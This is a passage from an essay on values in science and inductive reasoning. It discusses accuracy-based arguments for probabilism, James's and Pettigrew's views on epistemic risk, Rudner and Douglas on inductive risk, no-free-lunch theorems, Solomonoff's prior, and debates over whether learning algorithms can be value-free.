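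Some philosophers use accuracy to justify rules for belief. They measure the accuracy of a person's credence, which is her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who has a credence of 0.7 in rain and measures accuracy by absolute error will expect to be more accurate if she becomes certain of rain. The choice of measure therefore changes which belief is recommended, as well as what a forecaster reports.

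Statisticians call a measure of accuracy strictly proper if a person whose credences obey the rules of probability always expects her own credences to score better than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error isn't. Most people will feel that this counts against absolute error, because the credence that fits a chance of 0.7 is 0.7, not certainty. But if they choose a measure of accuracy using a prior view about which belief fits the evidence, they can't also use accuracy to justify that view.

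### What the accuracy arguments assume

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce tried to show, without any bets, that credences should obey the rules of probability. The reasoner who gave 0.6 to each of two boxes, only one of which held the prize, lost 20p by buying both tickets. Joyce's argument finds fault with her even if she never gambles. Add up the squared errors of her two credences and compare them with the errors of someone who gives 0.5 to each box:

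Credences of 0.6 and 0.6: 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50

The totals are the same whichever box holds the prize, so she would be more accurate with 0.5 and 0.5 in either case. Joyce proved a similar general result. Given his conditions on how to measure inaccuracy, anyone whose credences break the rules of probability could have had other credences that obey them and are more accurate in every possible case.

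Norton shows that Joyce's argument depends heavily on those conditions. With absolute error, both reasoners in the example score 1, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either. With the square root of the error, the even-handed reasoner scores about 1.41, while someone certain that each box holds the prize scores 1, which is better. Norton also shows that when there are more than two possibilities, squared error is the only power of the error that favours credences which obey the rules, and that even powers of 1.99 and 2.01 fail.

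The failure can be large. Suppose one of 28 boxes holds a prize, and a reasoner gives each box the same credence x and scores each credence by the fourth power of its error. Wherever the prize is, her total error is (1 − x)⁴ + 27x⁴, which is lowest when x is 1/4. Her credences then add up to 7 instead of 1, but her total error is about 0.42, compared with about 0.86 for someone who gives each box 1/28.

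Joyce had reasons for excluding such measures. One of his conditions (Weak Convexity) requires that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate. Joyce defended it on the grounds that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Another condition (Symmetry) leaves only squared error among the powers Norton considers. In 2009 Joyce conceded that some of his conditions were not well justified. He then relied on a new condition, that a reasonable measure never makes credences that obey the rules of probability less accurate in every case than credences that break them. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew objected that this gives probabilities a privileged status from the start.

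Norton concludes that Joyce's project is circular, and that every such proof will be, since the premises of a valid argument must be at least as strong as its conclusion. This general point is a weak objection, because people often learn something by deriving a surprising conclusion from premises they already accept. His more specific complaint is harder to answer. Someone who doesn't already think in probabilities has no evident reason to square her errors instead of raising them to some other power. Joyce's result still gives someone who accepts squared error a reason to obey the rules of probability that doesn't depend on wanting money.

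Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended this approach to learning in 2006. They imagined a person whose credences obey the rules of probability and who is about to learn the result of an experiment. She compares plans for what to believe after each possible result, and wants the plan with the highest expected accuracy, judged by her current credences. If her measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the best plan is to update by Bayes' rule.

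She starts with 0.5 confidence in each box, and the detector is right 80% of the time. If she plans to adopt 0.8 for the box it points to, as Bayes' rule requires, her expected squared error about that box is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. It is 0.25 if she plans to ignore the detector and 0.20 if she plans to become certain. With absolute error, the same three plans give 0.32, 0.50 and 0.20, so she should plan to become certain. The case for Bayes' rule therefore also depends on how she measures error.

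Neither result determines which prior she should start with. A prior of 0.9 for the left box satisfies the rules of probability as well as an even prior does, and no rival set of credences is more accurate than it in every case. Greaves and Wallace take her prior for granted and use it to calculate which plan she should expect to be most accurate.

### Believing truth and avoiding error

William James argued in "The Will to Believe", an essay of the 1890s, that the search for truth combines two aims, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. As Berker explains, someone who wanted only to believe truths could do so by believing everything, including every contradiction, while someone who wanted only to avoid error could believe nothing. Anyone who has both aims needs to decide how much a truth is worth compared with an error.

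Suppose believing a truth is worth 1, believing a falsehood is worth −c, and suspending judgement is worth 0. For a person who gives a claim probability p, the expected value of believing it is p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds c / (1 + c). If she counts an error as three times as bad as a truth is good, she should believe claims that are more than 75% probable. If she counts it as nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. So two people can agree that a prize is in the left box with probability 0.8, yet one will believe it while the other suspends judgement. The number c measures only how bad it is to be wrong, apart from any practical harm the mistake might cause. James thought that evidence could not settle how to weigh truth against error, and that the weighting expresses what he called our passional nature.

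In this example, the difference in values leaves the probabilities unchanged. Pettigrew goes further in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), arguing that people's attitudes to epistemic risk, the risk of being inaccurate, can lead them to different priors. A person with no evidence has no probabilities to calculate an expected loss with, so Pettigrew uses a rule for choosing without them. It is a generalised version of the economist Leonid Hurwicz's rule, in which a person weighs the best case against the worst.

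In a simple version with two boxes, a cautious person looks only at the worst case. She gives each box a credence of 0.5, because any other credence risks a larger squared error. A more adventurous person gives the best case a weight of 0.7 and the worst case a weight of 0.3. If she leans towards the left box with a credence of x, her weighted error is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x². This is the forecaster's formula with weights in place of chances, so her best credence is 0.7. By the same reasoning, she may give 0.7 to the right box instead.

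Now the detector points left. The cautious person moves from 0.5 to 0.8. An adventurous person who leaned left moves from 0.7 to about 0.90, and one who leaned right moves from 0.3 to about 0.63. All three care only about accuracy, saw the same evidence and followed Bayes' rule.

Pettigrew's argument supports the norm reading by showing precisely how a difference in values can lead to a difference in probabilities, which Kuhn's examples did not do. One could object that a person without evidence must treat the boxes alike, but that is itself a norm that needs defending. The values involved are narrow, however. A taste for epistemic risk doesn't determine which box a person favours, let alone what she hopes to find in it.

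### One false belief for many true ones

If true belief is a goal, it should sometimes be worth accepting one false belief in exchange for many true ones. Berker thinks this makes the view of epistemology as goal-directed implausible. He borrows a case from Roderick Firth and Richard Fumerton, in which a scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he doesn't. Her only chance of funding is a religious organisation that gives grants to believers, and she lies so badly that she would have to sincerely believe in God to get one. With the money, she would discover many important truths and correct many of her errors.

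Berker expects most people to agree that a belief in God adopted for this reason would not be rational or justified, however many truths it led to. He compares this objection to the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they let a doctor kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Some moral trade-offs between people may be acceptable, he says, but trade-offs between propositions never justify a belief. Assessing methods instead of single beliefs doesn't help, because a method that led scientists to believe in God in such circumstances could also lead to more truth overall.

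Defenders of the goal-directed picture could refuse to count truths that a belief only causes later. Or they could follow the epistemologist Richard Foley, for whom the goal is to have true beliefs and no false ones now, which makes the scientist's future discoveries irrelevant. Berker finds both replies ad hoc, since someone who values true beliefs has no obvious reason to care only about present ones. Foley's version also fits badly with deliberation, because a person who thinks a question over for ten minutes wants to have the right answer at the end.

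A smaller trade of this kind occurs in the example used for Joyce's argument. If the prize is in the left box, moving from credences of 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 raises the reasoner's squared error about that box from 0.16 to 0.25. Her squared error about the right box falls from 0.36 to 0.25, so her total error falls. This looks less objectionable than the scientist's trade, because the two credences are parts of one opinion about where the prize is. Still, anyone who accepts Berker's principle without exceptions has to explain why adding up the errors is allowed here.

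The scientist's case also bears on the goal reading. Someone whose only final goal was to believe as many important truths as possible would have good reason to get the grant, perhaps by joining a congregation and practising its habits until she believed in God. She could do this while recognising that the evidence is against God's existence, and her belief would still be unjustified. People who judge that belief by standards of evidence aren't ranking outcomes, even outcomes that consist only of true and false beliefs.

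## Does accepting a conclusion require a judgement about consequences?

William James's two aims, believing truths and avoiding errors, concern only whether a belief is right. A wrong belief can also hurt people. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to take this into account when they decide what to accept. ("Qua" means "in the role of".)

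His target was the value-free ideal of science. As Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers had distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification and reserved justification for reason and evidence. A chemist may get an idea from a dream or from her politics, but neither counts as support for it. Under this ideal, scientists should keep non-epistemic values out of justification, and the version that *Inductive risk* discusses also holds that they can, at least in principle. Values may still influence which topics scientists study and how they treat the people in their experiments.

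There are good reasons to want such an ideal. If scientists' values shape their findings, a patient who relies on those findings to choose a treatment is partly living by the scientists' values instead of her own. Scientists might also come to believe what they want to be true.

Rudner thought the usual attacks on the ideal of value-free science were weak. Critics had pointed out that having a science at all reflects a value, that scientists choose which problems to study, and that they have human preferences. Defenders could answer that the first two choices come before the scientific work, and that a perfect scientist wouldn't let her preferences affect her results. Rudner therefore looked for an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist.

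### How much evidence is enough?

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

If all four are true, scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with one that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. People should demand more confidence about the drug. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that their first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves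 the question in that form.

A short derivation shows how the costs of error determine the standard. Let p be the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and C2 the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Both costs are positive, and correct decisions cost nothing. A person who accepts the hypothesis is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a person who rejects it is wrong with probability p:

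Expected cost of accepting: (1 − p)C1

Expected cost of rejecting: pC2

Accepting is better when (1 − p)C1 is less than pC2. Adding pC1 to both sides turns this into C1 < p(C1 + C2), so she should accept the hypothesis when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.99 if wrongly accepting is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting.

Suppose an inspector has a batch of buckles and a batch of the drug, and initially thinks each is as likely to be good as bad. She has a test for each product that is right 80% of the time, whether the batch is good or bad, and repeated tests are independent. Each batch passes two tests. A good batch would do so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so by Bayes' rule each batch has a probability of 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94, of being good. For the buckles, rejecting a good batch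 and accepting a bad one each count as a loss of 1. For the drug, destroying a safe batch counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a poisonous one as a loss of 99.

| Batch | Probability that it is good | Threshold | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckles | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Drug | 0.94 | 0.99 | 5.82 | 0.94 |

She should accept the buckles and reject the drug on the same evidence. One successful test would have been enough for the buckles, but the drug would have to pass four.

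Stamenkovic points out in *The gap and the error arguments for values in science* that correct decisions have consequences too. The paper's formula, adapted from the philosopher Isaac Levi, gives each of the four possible outcomes its own utility. It reduces to the formula above if C1 is how much worse it is to accept a false hypothesis than to reject it, and C2 is how much worse it is to reject a true one than to accept it. If the drug is the only cure for a fatal disease, rejecting a good batch could be as bad as releasing a poisonous one. The threshold would then fall to 0.5, even though the poison is just as deadly.

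Using one threshold for every hypothesis still trades one kind of error against the other. Someone who accepts every hypothesis with a probability above 0.95 acts as if wrongly accepting were 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting, because a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. She may never have thought about this ratio, but Rudner claimed only that a full account of scientific method has to include a value judgement, not that every working scientist consciously makes one.

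### Leaving the decision to someone else

Three years later, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that anyone who accepts a hypothesis on such grounds has to consider the consequences of being wrong, but he denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. The hypothesis that the vaccine is free of active virus doesn't specify who will receive it. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.94. The physician considers wrongly using the vaccine 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, so she needs a probability of at least 0.99 and shouldn't use it. The vet considers wrongly using it only four times as bad,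 so he needs just 0.8 and should use it.

A physician treating a child needs stronger evidence for a hypothesis than a vet treating a monkey. When the evidence is enough for the vet but not the physician, a scientist can't accept or reject the hypothesis correctly for both. Always using the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for a law of nature, because people rely on it in many different decisions. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the physician and the vet decide for themselves.

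This is the simplest case of separating method from goals. The scientist can work out p without knowing C1 or C2, and everyone can use the same p even if C1 and C2 vary widely from person to person. In the two-box example, the probabilities were separate from the utilities u and v in the same way.

People can act without accepting a hypothesis, though they may feel that they have to accept one because many actions are all or nothing. Jeffrey contrasts a bettor, who can match the size of her stake to her confidence, with a skater, who must either go onto the ice or stay off it. If the skater is 80% sure that the ice will hold, she can decide whether to skate while remaining 80% sure.

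Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives hypotheses their probabilities. It also doesn't look much like science as people know it, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them a probability.

Rudner had already answered this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability of a hypothesis is p has accepted the hypothesis that its probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. Jeffrey responded that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered Rudner's argument one of the most serious objections to his view.

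In his answer, Rudner confuses having a degree of confidence with accepting a claim about it. A man can be 94% confident that he locked his front door without first accepting the statement "my confidence is 94%". If he had to accept it, he would presumably need a probability for that statement, then one for the next, and so on without end. Following other work, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reply in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that the series soon stops in a well-run study, because the statistics put fairly precise limits on the uncertainty due to chance. Scientists have to use other methods, such as control groups and repeated studies, to look for biased instruments and other systematic errors.

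After arriving at a probability of 0.94, a scientist still has to decide whether to publish it or spend another month checking it, and the right choice may depend on what people will do with the number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to object to Rudner's original argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. The revised argument relies partly on the difference between private and public decisions. For example, an adviser may privately be 94% confident that a chemical is safe, but the official form may offer only "safe" and "not shown to be safe". She can't choose sensibly between them without considering what officials will do next.

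### Counting tumours in rats

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) extends the argument to choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Officials who receive only the final result can't weigh the risks of choices they never see. Douglas also argues that because people treat scientists as authorities, scientists can often foresee who will suffer if they are wrong, and that they have the same responsibility as anyone else to consider that harm.

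Her main example is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators use studies of rats to decide how much dioxin to allow in the environment. If a study makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, industry pays for unnecessary precautions. If a study makes it look safer than it is, more people may become ill.

The toxicologists first need a significance level, which is the probability that their test will show an effect when there isn't one. Lowering it from 5% to 1% reduces false alarms but makes the test more likely to miss a real effect. Studying more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a 1990s estimate that even a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million.

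Someone must then decide which rats have cancer. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxin. Pathologists have evaluated its slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. Their results differed. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after their evaluation.

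Suppose that 10 of 50 slides clearly show tumours and another 8 are doubtful. A pathologist who classifies every doubtful slide as healthy will report a cancer rate of 20% and probably miss some tumours. If another classifies them all as cancerous, she will report a rate of 36%, probably counting some healthy slides as cancerous. A colleague who follows Jeffrey's advice and reports only probabilities will then report different probabilities depending on which pathologist's count she uses.

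Hiding the doses from the pathologists might spread their errors evenly across the groups. Douglas replies that this couldn't fully work for these slides, because livers from the two higher-dose groups also showed signs of poisoning that an expert would recognise, and most of the doubtful cases came from those groups.

Finally, the scientists have to decide whether the results show that there is a safe dose. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given no dioxin. But if that dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would contain on average only half an extra case, too few for the study to detect. On the other hand, eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose showed signs of poisoning. The cancer may therefore have been a by-product of liver damage that doesn't occur at low doses. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100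 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

A defender of Jeffrey could suggest that the pathologists also report their doubts. If each of the 8 doubtful slides has a 50% chance of showing cancer, they add 4 expected tumours to the 10 clear ones, which makes the expected rate 28%. The pathologists can work this out without considering who might be harmed. But they also have to decide which slides to examine again and when to stop, and no laboratory can report every doubt. Douglas's case is therefore a strong account of how people do science, but a weaker proof that nobody could keep values out even in principle.

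*Inductive risk* comes to a similar conclusion about an ideal scientist. She can set her threshold for acceptance using only how much each outcome helps or harms science, so she doesn't have to consider public health. But if two options are equally good for science, she should choose the one that is better for public health. Such ties may be fairly common, since limited evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.4.

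Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", also thought that when accepting a hypothesis leads to no particular action, scientists should judge the outcomes by the goals of science. Douglas accepts that some research has no foreseeable effect outside its own field. Her example is work on beams of atoms, where it is hard to imagine a mistake hurting anyone.

### Fallibilism and wishful thinking

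Uygun Tunç and Tunç object that the argument from inductive risk poses no problem for science beyond fallibilism, the view that evidence falls short of proof. Everyone in the debate already accepts fallibilism, and it doesn't follow that moral or political values have to make up the difference.

They argue that scientific fields have epistemic reasons for their thresholds, such as typical study size and the proportion of tested hypotheses that are likely to be true. Shared thresholds also allow scientists to compare studies and combine their results. Economists and psychologists commonly use the 5% significance level whether a hypothesis appeals to liberals or conservatives. Moral values also don't provide a precise cut-off. Someone might raise the level to 9% to avoid missing a drug's side effects, but she couldn't use her values to justify accepting a p-value of 0.0899 and rejecting one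 of 0.0901.

Values don't provide a precise cut-off, but Rudner's argument doesn't depend on one. Nobody can explain why a speed limit should be 30 and not 31, yet a nearby school is still a reason to lower it. Fallibilism by itself implies that the inspector may be wrong about the drug, but it doesn't determine how sure she needs to be before releasing it, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

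The case for shared standards is more persuasive when scientists are deciding what to add to the common body of knowledge, which Uygun Tunç and Tunç distinguish from making practical decisions. In practical decisions, the consequences of error are hard to ignore. An inspector would be negligent, for example, to release a drug because it had met the standard for belt buckles.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç also argue that using social values to set thresholds leads to wishful thinking. Douglas tries to prevent this by giving values only an indirect role. On her view, values can help determine which errors to risk, but they are not evidence, so wanting a claim to be true does not support it.

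*Inductive risk* identifies two ways in which values could still override the evidence. First, someone may think that wrongly accepting a hypothesis is a million times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Her threshold for accepting it is then about 0.999999, and if no realistic study could reach that, she will reject the hypothesis whatever the evidence shows. Second, she may prefer an error to the truth when the error is more convenient. A placebo, for example, can help patients because they falsely believe it is a real drug. If she would rather accept a hypothesis when it is false and reject it when it is true, C1 and C2 are both negative, so the inequality reverses and she accepts the hypothesis only when its probability is low.

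The paper treats a decision driven by ethics as a moral choice, not a scientific finding. This seems right, because a regulator can ban a chemical that is 99.99% likely to be safe without believing that it is dangerous. If she let the stakes change her estimate of the probability, she would be guilty of wishful, or perhaps fearful, thinking.

If a cautious pathologist counts every doubtful dioxin slide as cancerous, she raises the reported cancer rate. A cautious regulator who reads the report may then demand an extra margin of safety, without knowing that the rate already includes one. The resulting rule could be stricter than either of them wanted, even if both have good values. This is a practical reason to report doubtful slides as doubtful whenever possible, and to consider the consequences of error only when someone has to act.

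The argument from inductive risk therefore supports the judgement reading of the slogan, at least for people who accept conclusions and act on them. It doesn't support the goal reading, because the threshold formula works for any positive C1 and C2. A drug company that cares only about sales might set C1 at 1 and C2 at 3, and release a batch whenever the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.25. Its arithmetic would be as correct as the inspector's, and it could use the same tests and prior. Rudner didn't think existing scientific method could determine what C1 and C2 should be. He ended his paper by calling for a science of ethics to help determine which value judgements scientists ought to make, and he expected that even properly starting it would take many generations.

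## Must a learner prefer some hypotheses before seeing the evidence?

An inspector who tests a batch of medicine has to begin with some probability that the batch is good, and she can't use her tests to determine what it should be. Suppose she has tested the first 10 of 500 vials and found them all pure. Each of the other 490 is either pure or contaminated, so the batch could be in any of 2^490 states, all consistent with her results. She will probably conclude that the rest are pure too, but her results would have been the same if the filling machine had broken down after the tenth vial.

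Any finite body of evidence fits many incompatible hypotheses, which philosophers call underdetermination. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson compares people who want to rely on evidence alone to a television detective who asked witnesses for "just the facts". Facts alone would never lead anyone to a conclusion about something they hadn't observed. The inspector could add that the machine has always been reliable, but this reply runs into David Hume's problem of induction, because it also assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones.

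She therefore needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" here doesn't imply unfairness.

### Eight ways to label three berries

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which compare how well different learning rules do across all possible situations. Suppose, for example, that a castaway finds red, blue and white berries, and each kind is either edible or not. She has tried the red and the blue and has to guess about the white. The table lists every possible combination, with "yes" for edible, and shows how two guessing rules would do.

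| Red | Blue | White | Guess that white is like blue | Guess that white is unlike blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each of these rules, like any other she could use, is right in four of the eight rows. Whatever she learned about the red and blue berries fits exactly two rows, one where white berries are edible and one where they aren't, so her guess about the white berries is right in one of the two.

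Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe a case in which someone guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 rules for guessing. Every rule is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three days in exactly one other.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Data scientists often choose between methods by testing them on data they have held back and keeping the one that does best. On Wolpert's interpretation, they have no more formal justification for this than for keeping the one that does worst.

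Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that his average gives every row the same weight, as if a coin toss had decided whether each kind of berry was edible. In such a world, a castaway who had safely eaten a thousand kinds would still know nothing about the next. Since nobody can learn there, it is hardly surprising that no learning rule does better than another. Suppose the castaway instead gives a probability of 0.3 to each of the two rows in which all the berries are alike, and splits the remaining 0.4 equally among the other six. If the red and blue berries turn out to be edible, the probability that the white ones are too is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4/6), or about 0.82.

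Wolpert thought that people who reject equal weights must justify the weights they prefer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must also justify his. This seems fair, since equal weights are also an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker conclusion, that for any rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. The castaway's 0.82 depends on the weights she started with, and if the white berries are poisonous, it will have misled her.

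### A prior over every program

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of information and computation, proposed a prior in the 1960s that was meant to cover every case. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends it as following two old pieces of advice. One, associated with Epicurus, is to keep every theory that fits the observations. The other, Occam's razor, is to prefer simpler theories.

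To use the prior, a learner writes her observations as a string of 0s and 1s, x, and considers every computer program whose output begins with x. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), with ℓ(p) for the length of a program p in bits, x gets the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The term 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of writing p by tossing a fair coin for each of its bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. To find the probability that the next symbol is 1, the learner divides the weight of x followed by 1 by the weight of x.

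Suppose the learner has seen 1111 and, for simplicity, only two programs fit. One is 5 bits long and prints 1s forever. The other is 8 bits long and prints four 1s followed by 0s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the probability of another 1 is 8/9. Both programs fit the evidence perfectly, so the 8/9 comes entirely from their lengths.

But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a recipe depends on whether the cook already knows how to make pastry. Solomonoff's prior uses a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine if the program begins with suitable instructions. There are infinitely many universal machines, and each gives its own version of the prior.

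The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let q be the instructions that make U imitate V. Anyone can turn a program for V into a program for U by putting q in front, which adds ℓ(q) bits. Writing K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x on a given machine, this means that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + ℓ(q)

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the corresponding limit for the priors:

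M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × M_V(x)

The same holds with U and V swapped and a different q. Since neither constant depends on x, researchers in this field usually treat the choice of machine as unimportant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this view and attributes to the theory only the predictions that hold for every universal machine. One such prediction is that the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer.

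For a learner with limited evidence, however, the constant can matter a great deal. A difference of 10 bits changes the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Suppose hypothesis A gives each symbol a probability of 0.8 of being 1, and hypothesis B gives it a probability of 0.8 of being 0. On machine U, A takes 20 bits and B takes 30. On machine V, A takes 30 and B takes 20. Each 0 is four times as probable under B as under A, so it multiplies the odds for B by four.

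| Evidence | Odds on machine U | Odds on machine V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for B |
| Five 0s | even | about a million to 1 for B |
| Ten 0s | 1,024 to 1 for B | about a billion to 1 for B |

After five observations, a person using U is undecided and a person using V is practically certain, though both have followed Bayes' rule correctly. After ten, both are confident of B. If the difference had been 1,000 bits instead of 10, the person using U would have needed 500 zeros in a row to become undecided.

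Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that it matters whether the machines or the sequence are chosen first. If two people fix their machines and then watch a sequence grow, the difference between their values of K(x), divided by the length of the sequence, approaches zero. But if the sequence comes first, they can choose machines that make the difference as large as they like. Scientists are usually in the second position, since they must draw a conclusion from a given amount of data.

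Solomonoff's prior also faces a practical obstacle, because no computer can calculate it exactly. In 1963, Hilary Putnam published an argument that shows why no computer can run a universal predictor. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence that defeats it. The next symbol is 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct symbol a probability above 0.5. Yet a computer can generate the sequence, so another program could predict it perfectly.

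Defenders of Solomonoff's prior can say that different versions agree in the long run, and that computers can approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these answers don't work together. Sterkenburg says the long-run agreement holds for the exact priors, while two computable approximations may never agree. He adds that any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and limits on its running time. "Approximate the Solomonoff prior" is therefore very weak advice until someone specifies the machine, and that choice is an inductive bias.

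### Is the preference a value or a bet?

A preference for short programs looks like a guess about the world. It can be wrong, and evidence can overcome it, as the ten zeros did for the person using U. Evidence doesn't overcome values in this way. A woman who loves her brother may learn unpleasant facts about him and still love him without making any error in reasoning.

A learner who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero has a bias that no evidence can correct, because updating by Bayes' rule will never raise that probability. But her bias is still about a matter of fact.

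Her reason for making this bet rather than another is harder to explain. She had no evidence when she chose the machine, so she may have chosen it for convenience, because it was on her desk, or for taste, because she finds its programs elegant. But someone who backs a horse because she likes its name is still betting that it will win. Her taste explains the bet, but it gives nobody else a reason to expect the horse to win.

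She might answer that a preference for simplicity has been shown to work, because Solomonoff's method is guaranteed to succeed eventually on every sequence that a computer can generate. Sterkenburg doubts that the guarantee is due to simplicity. It holds because the prior gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and it would still hold if she described the same prior without mentioning short programs. So the guarantee doesn't show that simplicity, one of Kuhn's criteria, is a good guide for a learner with limited data.

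### Johnson's argument that algorithms cannot be value-free

Johnson thinks values go deeper than this. She asks whether learning algorithms could be value-free even in principle, if they were designed by a superhuman engineer who didn't care about money or status. She considers only algorithms that people use to make or support real decisions, and excludes imaginary programs that have no contact with human life.

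Johnson's argument begins with underdetermination. Data alone never lead to a conclusion about new cases, so every learner needs what she calls canons of inference, which are assumptions or criteria that narrow down the hypotheses. Defenders of the value-free ideal would restrict the engineer to epistemic canons, such as Kuhn's. Johnson replies, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can separate epistemic canons from other canons without relying on social or political values. She gives two versions of the argument.

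The first concerns how people justify their choice of canons. Longino contrasts novelty with Kuhn's criterion of consistency with accepted theories. Novelty is a criterion from feminist philosophy of science that favours theories which depart from accepted ones. Someone who thinks that accepted theories have helped hide the oppression of women has a political reason to want novelty. Johnson reads Longino as saying that someone who chooses consistency in the same situation is accepting the status quo, which is also political. If the engineer tries to defend her choice by citing another epistemic criterion, she will have to defend that one too.

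In the second version, social values partly constitute the canons themselves, so even an engineer who consults only epistemic criteria takes on those values. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. On her account, the clinical trials ignored average differences in how men and women metabolise the drug, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity. The trial researchers assumed one kind of patient instead of two, and they assumed that patient was male because their society treated men as the standard case.

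An imaginary drug works best at 10 mg for men and 5 mg for women. An engineer wants a single dose for everyone that minimizes the average squared error, so she takes the mean of the patients' best doses. If 80% of the patients in her data are men, the result is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 mg, which is much too high for women. If half are men, it is 7.5 mg. She has to decide how much each group's errors should count, and that is partly a moral question. If her model allows a separate dose for each sex, she gets 10 mg and 5 mg whatever the proportions are.

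This supports part of Johnson's case. A simple model's errors can harm some people, and the aim of being accurate doesn't determine who they should be. But the assumption that one dose would suit everybody was also a false belief about human bodies, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had good reason to test it. The example shows that social attitudes can make a false assumption look natural, but not that simplicity always contains a social value.

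Johnson also considers the reply that a program could follow Jeffrey's advice and report only probabilities. She allows that this might leave a small value-free core. But most learning programs go on to classify cases, and their designers would still have to choose the methods that produce the probabilities.

### Sterkenburg on where the values enter

Sterkenburg replies to Johnson in *Values in Machine Learning*. In the 2024 draft, Sterkenburg argued that underdetermination alone doesn't warrant calling learning algorithms value-laden. In the December 2025 version, Sterkenburg still considers the direct argument from underdetermination too quick, but agrees that non-epistemic judgements are inevitable in practice. Starting with the most abstract of three levels, Sterkenburg looks for epistemic and non-epistemic reasons behind both general learning rules and the inductive biases that designers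 add to them.

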